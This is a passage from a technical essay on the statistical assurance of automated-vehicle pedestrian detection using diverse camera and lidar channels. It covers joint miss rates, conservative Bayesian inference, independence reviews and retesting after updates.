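If the record contains one joint miss, the upper limit rises from ten to about 16 per million. The developer then needs about 174,000 further encounters without another joint miss to bring it back to ten. One joint miss does not refute independence, because two independent channels would have a 26% chance of at least one in 300,000 encounters. Two or more would be much stronger evidence against independence, since independent channels would have only about a 4% chance of producing them.

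Now suppose there are three joint misses, all at night in rain. The upper limit is about 26 per million for the whole record but about one in 390 for night rain. Both channels missed the same three of the 3,000 pedestrians they encountered in night rain, or one in 1,000, so the two-channel car does no better there than one channel does on average. In a city where night rain accounts for 10% of encounters instead of 1%, night rain alone would cause the same car to miss about 100 pedestrians per million encounters overall.

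The claim fails in night rain, but the developer could exclude that condition and keep the claim for the others. The remaining 297,000 encounters still support a limit of about ten per million, provided the developer did not choose the boundary to fit the failures. Redefining the conditions after seeing the failures can make almost any record look clean, so the developer should confirm the narrower claim with new encounters. The car must also recognise night rain reliably and then stop operating or slow down enough to be safe.

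Even if no joint miss had occurred in those 3,000 encounters, they would support a limit of only one in 1,000 for night rain. Supporting a limit of ten per million would take 300,000 encounters in night rain.

### Combining prior reasons with test results

Bayesian inference lets engineers include their belief that the channels differ in the safety argument. They express the belief in a prior, which is a probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, and update the prior with test results. However, a developer may have grounds for one statement, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below a certain value, but not for a whole distribution. When tests produce few or no failures, the unjustified parts of the prior can determine the answer.

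Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only what the evidence justifies, and the method finds the prior that agrees with those statements and gives the least favourable result. Suppose the assessor has prior confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a goal ε. After n trials without a failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than a less demanding limit p is at least

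θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

In this worst case, the failure rate is either exactly ε, which barely meets the system's goal, or just above p, which makes the claim barely false. These two possibilities are the hardest to tell apart by testing.

Zhao and colleagues apply the formula to deaths per mile of driving. American drivers had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, and the example assumes a company that aims to be 100 times safer. If the company is already 90% confident that it has reached this goal, it needs 69 million miles without a fatality to be 95% confident that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers. With only 10% prior confidence, it needs 476 million. The usual calculation without a prior gives 275 million, so a strong prior can cut the required driving by three-quarters, but a weak one increases it.

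The same formula applies to joint misses. The table assumes a goal of one per million, the rate expected if the channels fail independently.

| Prior confidence that the joint miss rate is at most 1 per million | Limit after 300,000 clean encounters, per million | Clean encounters needed for a limit of 2 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.5 | 750,000 |
| 50% | 11 | 2.9 million |
| 10% | 18 | 5.1 million |
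| No prior (3/N rule) | 10 | 1.5 million |

In the first three rows, 95% is the probability that the rate is below the limit. The last row uses classical 95% confidence, meaning that a rate above the limit would have produced a clean record at most 5% of the time.

With a 90% prior, the record supports a limit about three times lower than the 3/N rule does, but still doesn't support the target of one per million. To claim even two per million after 300,000 encounters, the developer would have to be 93% confident beforehand, and the encounters would only raise this to 95%. No amount of testing can raise a 90% prior to 95% confidence in the target, because in the worst case the true rate is so close to one per million that tests cannot distinguish the two. The developer would need a reason to expect a rate below the target, but for these channels that means expecting them to do better than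 independent ones.

The developer also has to justify the prior. In the example by Zhao and colleagues, 90% confidence might be reasonable because the learned driving system is backed up by simple safety channels that use no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. They suggest estimating such confidence from the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be free of safety faults. A developer with two learned channels would need a comparable record of measured joint miss rates for camera and lidar pairs. The Mobileye documents described earlier contain no such measurements. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) observes that nobody can expect the software of an automated vehicle to be free of faults, which rules out one possible source of confidence. Its conservative Bayesian approach allows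 for tests that may not be independent, as when many encounters come from the same journeys.

A single joint miss has a much larger effect here than under the 3/N rule. Suppose the assessor with the 90% prior also believes that the joint rate cannot be lower than one per ten million, because some pedestrians step out from behind obstacles too late for any sensor. After 300,000 encounters without a joint miss, the assessor has 95% confidence in the limit of 3.5 per million. If both channels miss the next pedestrian, that confidence falls to 42%, and restoring it takes about 970,000 more encounters without a joint miss. Confidence falls this far because, in the worst case, a car that meets its goal almost never has a joint miss, so even one suggests that the car does not meet its goal.

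The amount of detail in the failure log also matters. Salako and Muhammad compare assessors who know only that a classifier failed with assessors who know whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. If there are no failures, both groups need the same number of tests. After one failure, an assessor with the simple log can regain confidence through further testing. An assessor who knows the type of failure may have to give up the claim, because the stated prior allows that a good classifier practically never fails in that way. The simple log therefore omits a reason for doubt, and a claim based on it can be dangerously optimistic. With evidence that neither type of failure can be arbitrarily rare, one failure no longer forces the assessor to give up the claim. For the car, the log should record which channel failed, whether it missed a pedestrian or raised a false alarm, and the conditions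 at the time.

### How a reviewer tests independence

Reviewers should examine the history of the channels before looking at test scores. They can ask the following questions about each channel separately, then compare the answers.

| What to trace | Question | Example of an answer that weakens the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which recordings, simulators and pretrained weights did the developers use? | Both channels learned from the same summer of driving |
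| Labels | Who labelled the data, and how did they handle doubtful cases? | Both sets of annotators skipped anyone more than half hidden |
| Suppliers | Who built each part, including subcontractors' work? | Two suppliers bought the same detection software |
| Tools | Which programs trained, compressed and installed the networks? | One conversion tool reduces the precision of both networks |
| Hardware | What do the channels share inside the car? | One heater keeps ice off both sensors |
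| Requirements | Who decided what counts as a pedestrian and how early is early enough? | One document omits people sitting in the road |

The developer should explain what prevents each shared item from causing joint misses, and the reviewer can then check the recordings for that item's effects. For example, if both sets of annotators skipped half-hidden people, an independent annotator should label a sample of them, and engineers should run both channels on that sample.

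The reviewer should also inspect the raw recordings of every joint failure to see whether one cause explains both misses. If rain blurred the camera's image while an unrelated software fault stopped the lidar, the event may be little more than coincidence. If rain affected both sensors, there will probably be more such events. Both kinds count as joint failures in the calculation, however good the explanation is.

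When there are no joint failures to inspect, the reviewer can examine how close the system came to one. Suppose the lidar normally detects pedestrians three seconds before the deadline, but only half a second before it when the camera misses them. The lidar still caught every pedestrian the camera missed, but those pedestrians were clearly harder for it to detect. This comparison uses all 300 camera misses, so it can reveal dependence long before a joint miss occurs.

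The next tests cover conditions that are hard for both channels, such as a person in dark clothes standing still at night in rain. If the car completes 300 independent trials without a joint miss, the upper limit on the joint miss rate for that condition is 1%. If the condition accounts for one in 10,000 encounters in ordinary driving, it can add at most one joint miss per million encounters. The trials should vary the people, places and intensity of the rain, since repeating one scene 300 times mostly tests that scene.

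Before these tests, the reviewer should ask the developer what result would show that the channels are diverse in name only. Reasonable answers include a second joint miss in the 300,000 encounters, a sharp loss of warning time in one channel when the other fails, or a supposedly different network that shares as many failures with the original as a retrained copy does. If the developer can't name one, the claim of diversity is too vague to test. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that a learned component be tested and evaluated by a team independent of its developers. This independence also makes it harder to adjust the criteria after seeing the results.

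### What to measure again after an update

A better accuracy score is not enough to approve an update. In a retraining experiment on computer-network traffic, part of their TIGARS project, Bloomfield and colleagues doubled the training data. This raised the classifier's accuracy from 97.7% to 99%, but the retrained classifier misclassified 784 test sessions that the earlier version had classified correctly.

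At the stated accuracies, retraining reduced the errors among the 170,603 test sessions from about 3,900 to about 1,700. It therefore corrected about 3,000 errors and introduced those 784, so nearly half of the remaining errors were new. Groups of networks likewise improved on average but made new errors. Bloomfield and colleagues note that no theory yet guarantees that the benefits of retraining outweigh these regression faults.

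Similar errors in the car could add joint misses. Suppose developers retrain the camera network with more images of people in glare, and its misses fall from 300 to 150 in the recorded encounters. It might now detect 200 of the people it used to miss but miss 50 whom it used to detect. If ten of those 50 are people in dark clothes whom the lidar also misses, joint misses rise from none to ten, or 33 per million, which makes the car much more dangerous even though the camera misses half as many people.

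Before the update, the camera detected all 300 pedestrians whom the lidar missed. These encounters are the most informative to rerun, because any new camera miss among them is a joint miss. If the updated camera also detects all 300, the record still has no joint misses and the limit of ten per million still applies.

The developer can repeat this check by running the new software on recordings of all 300,000 encounters without driving them again, provided those encounters have not influenced its training or selection. Engineers should also repeat the measurements by condition, compare warning times, and recount false alarms and disagreements, since the adjudicator's behaviour depends on them. They will have to make new recordings if a sensor is replaced, and they should add some new encounters after every update in case the old ones no longer represent the streets where the car drives.

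How much old evidence carries over depends on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculated this for a car whose first version had driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough for 95% confidence that it was as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is certain that the second version is at least as safe as the first, the second version needs no further driving. At 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million more miles without a fatality, and at 80%, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the first version's total because the 90% prior confidence in the safety goal applied only to the first version. For the second, the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse. The same calculation applies when a car moves to a new city. Retraining can introduce new errors while improving the average, so a higher accuracy score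 is a poor reason for claiming 99% confidence that the new version is no worse.

### How much weight the argument can bear

Bloomfield and Rushby favour defence in depth, in which several layers of protection guard the machine-learned component and at least some of those layers are simple enough to assure by conventional methods. They don't expect anyone to validate that the two channels are independent, so they think the pair deserves only modest confidence and should not be the only protection.

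TIGARS takes a similar position but focuses more on what developers should do. Bloomfield and colleagues call diversity a sound principle and recommend it for reducing the trust needed in any single learned component. They also say that developers should not assume that failures are independent and should, where possible, estimate their correlation from experimental data. Diversity can come from different sensors, training data, network designs and development tools, but it makes the system more complex and gives attackers more targets. They therefore recommend an explicit strategy for balancing these drawbacks against the benefits.

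They conclude from past experiments that a second, diverse program reduces the probability of failure by one or two orders of magnitude on average. The experiments used conventional programs, including thousands of entries in a programming contest, so the figure is only a rough guide for cameras and lidars. For the car, this reduction would mean between 10 and 100 joint misses per million, and the test record supports the lower end of that range. The target of one per million requires a reduction of three orders of magnitude, more than the average pair of programs achieved. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* similarly describes the independence that diversity introduces as typically limited.

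More sceptical researchers would give no credit for the remaining factor of ten. Butler and Finelli reject subjective arguments for independence at very low failure rates, and Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments with neural networks gave correlations far above what the target allows. Zhao and colleagues are more willing to use prior reasons, but they also accept that some reliability targets will remain too high to verify in practice. Their method makes it easier to trace the disagreement to the prior, because only someone who accepts the 90% prior can claim 3.5 per million from the same 300,000 encounters.

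On this evidence, the claim should use ten per million. The differences between the channels are a good reason to choose the design and to expect it to do better than that, but they do not justify a specific better figure. This matters most when the developer has used the claim of independence to save effort elsewhere, for example through ASIL decomposition. If each channel is as good as the developer could make it, underestimating the dependence between them reduces the extra protection, but if the developer accepted weaker channels because there were two, it may leave the car less safe than one good channel would have.

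A developer who needs a joint miss rate of one per million encounters has to find support outside the pair. A simple third channel could provide it in conditions where the claim that this channel may be perfect is credible. Otherwise the developer needs more evidence, some of which may have to come from running a limited service. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and others on releasing automated vehicles in stages, with each stage allowing only as much driving as the evidence so far supports. Under the 3/N rule, the developer needs three million encounters without a joint miss to support the target. If the true rate is ten per million, both channels will miss the same pedestrian about 30 times in that many encounters, so the cars would need attentive safety drivers or speeds low enough for people to get out of the way.
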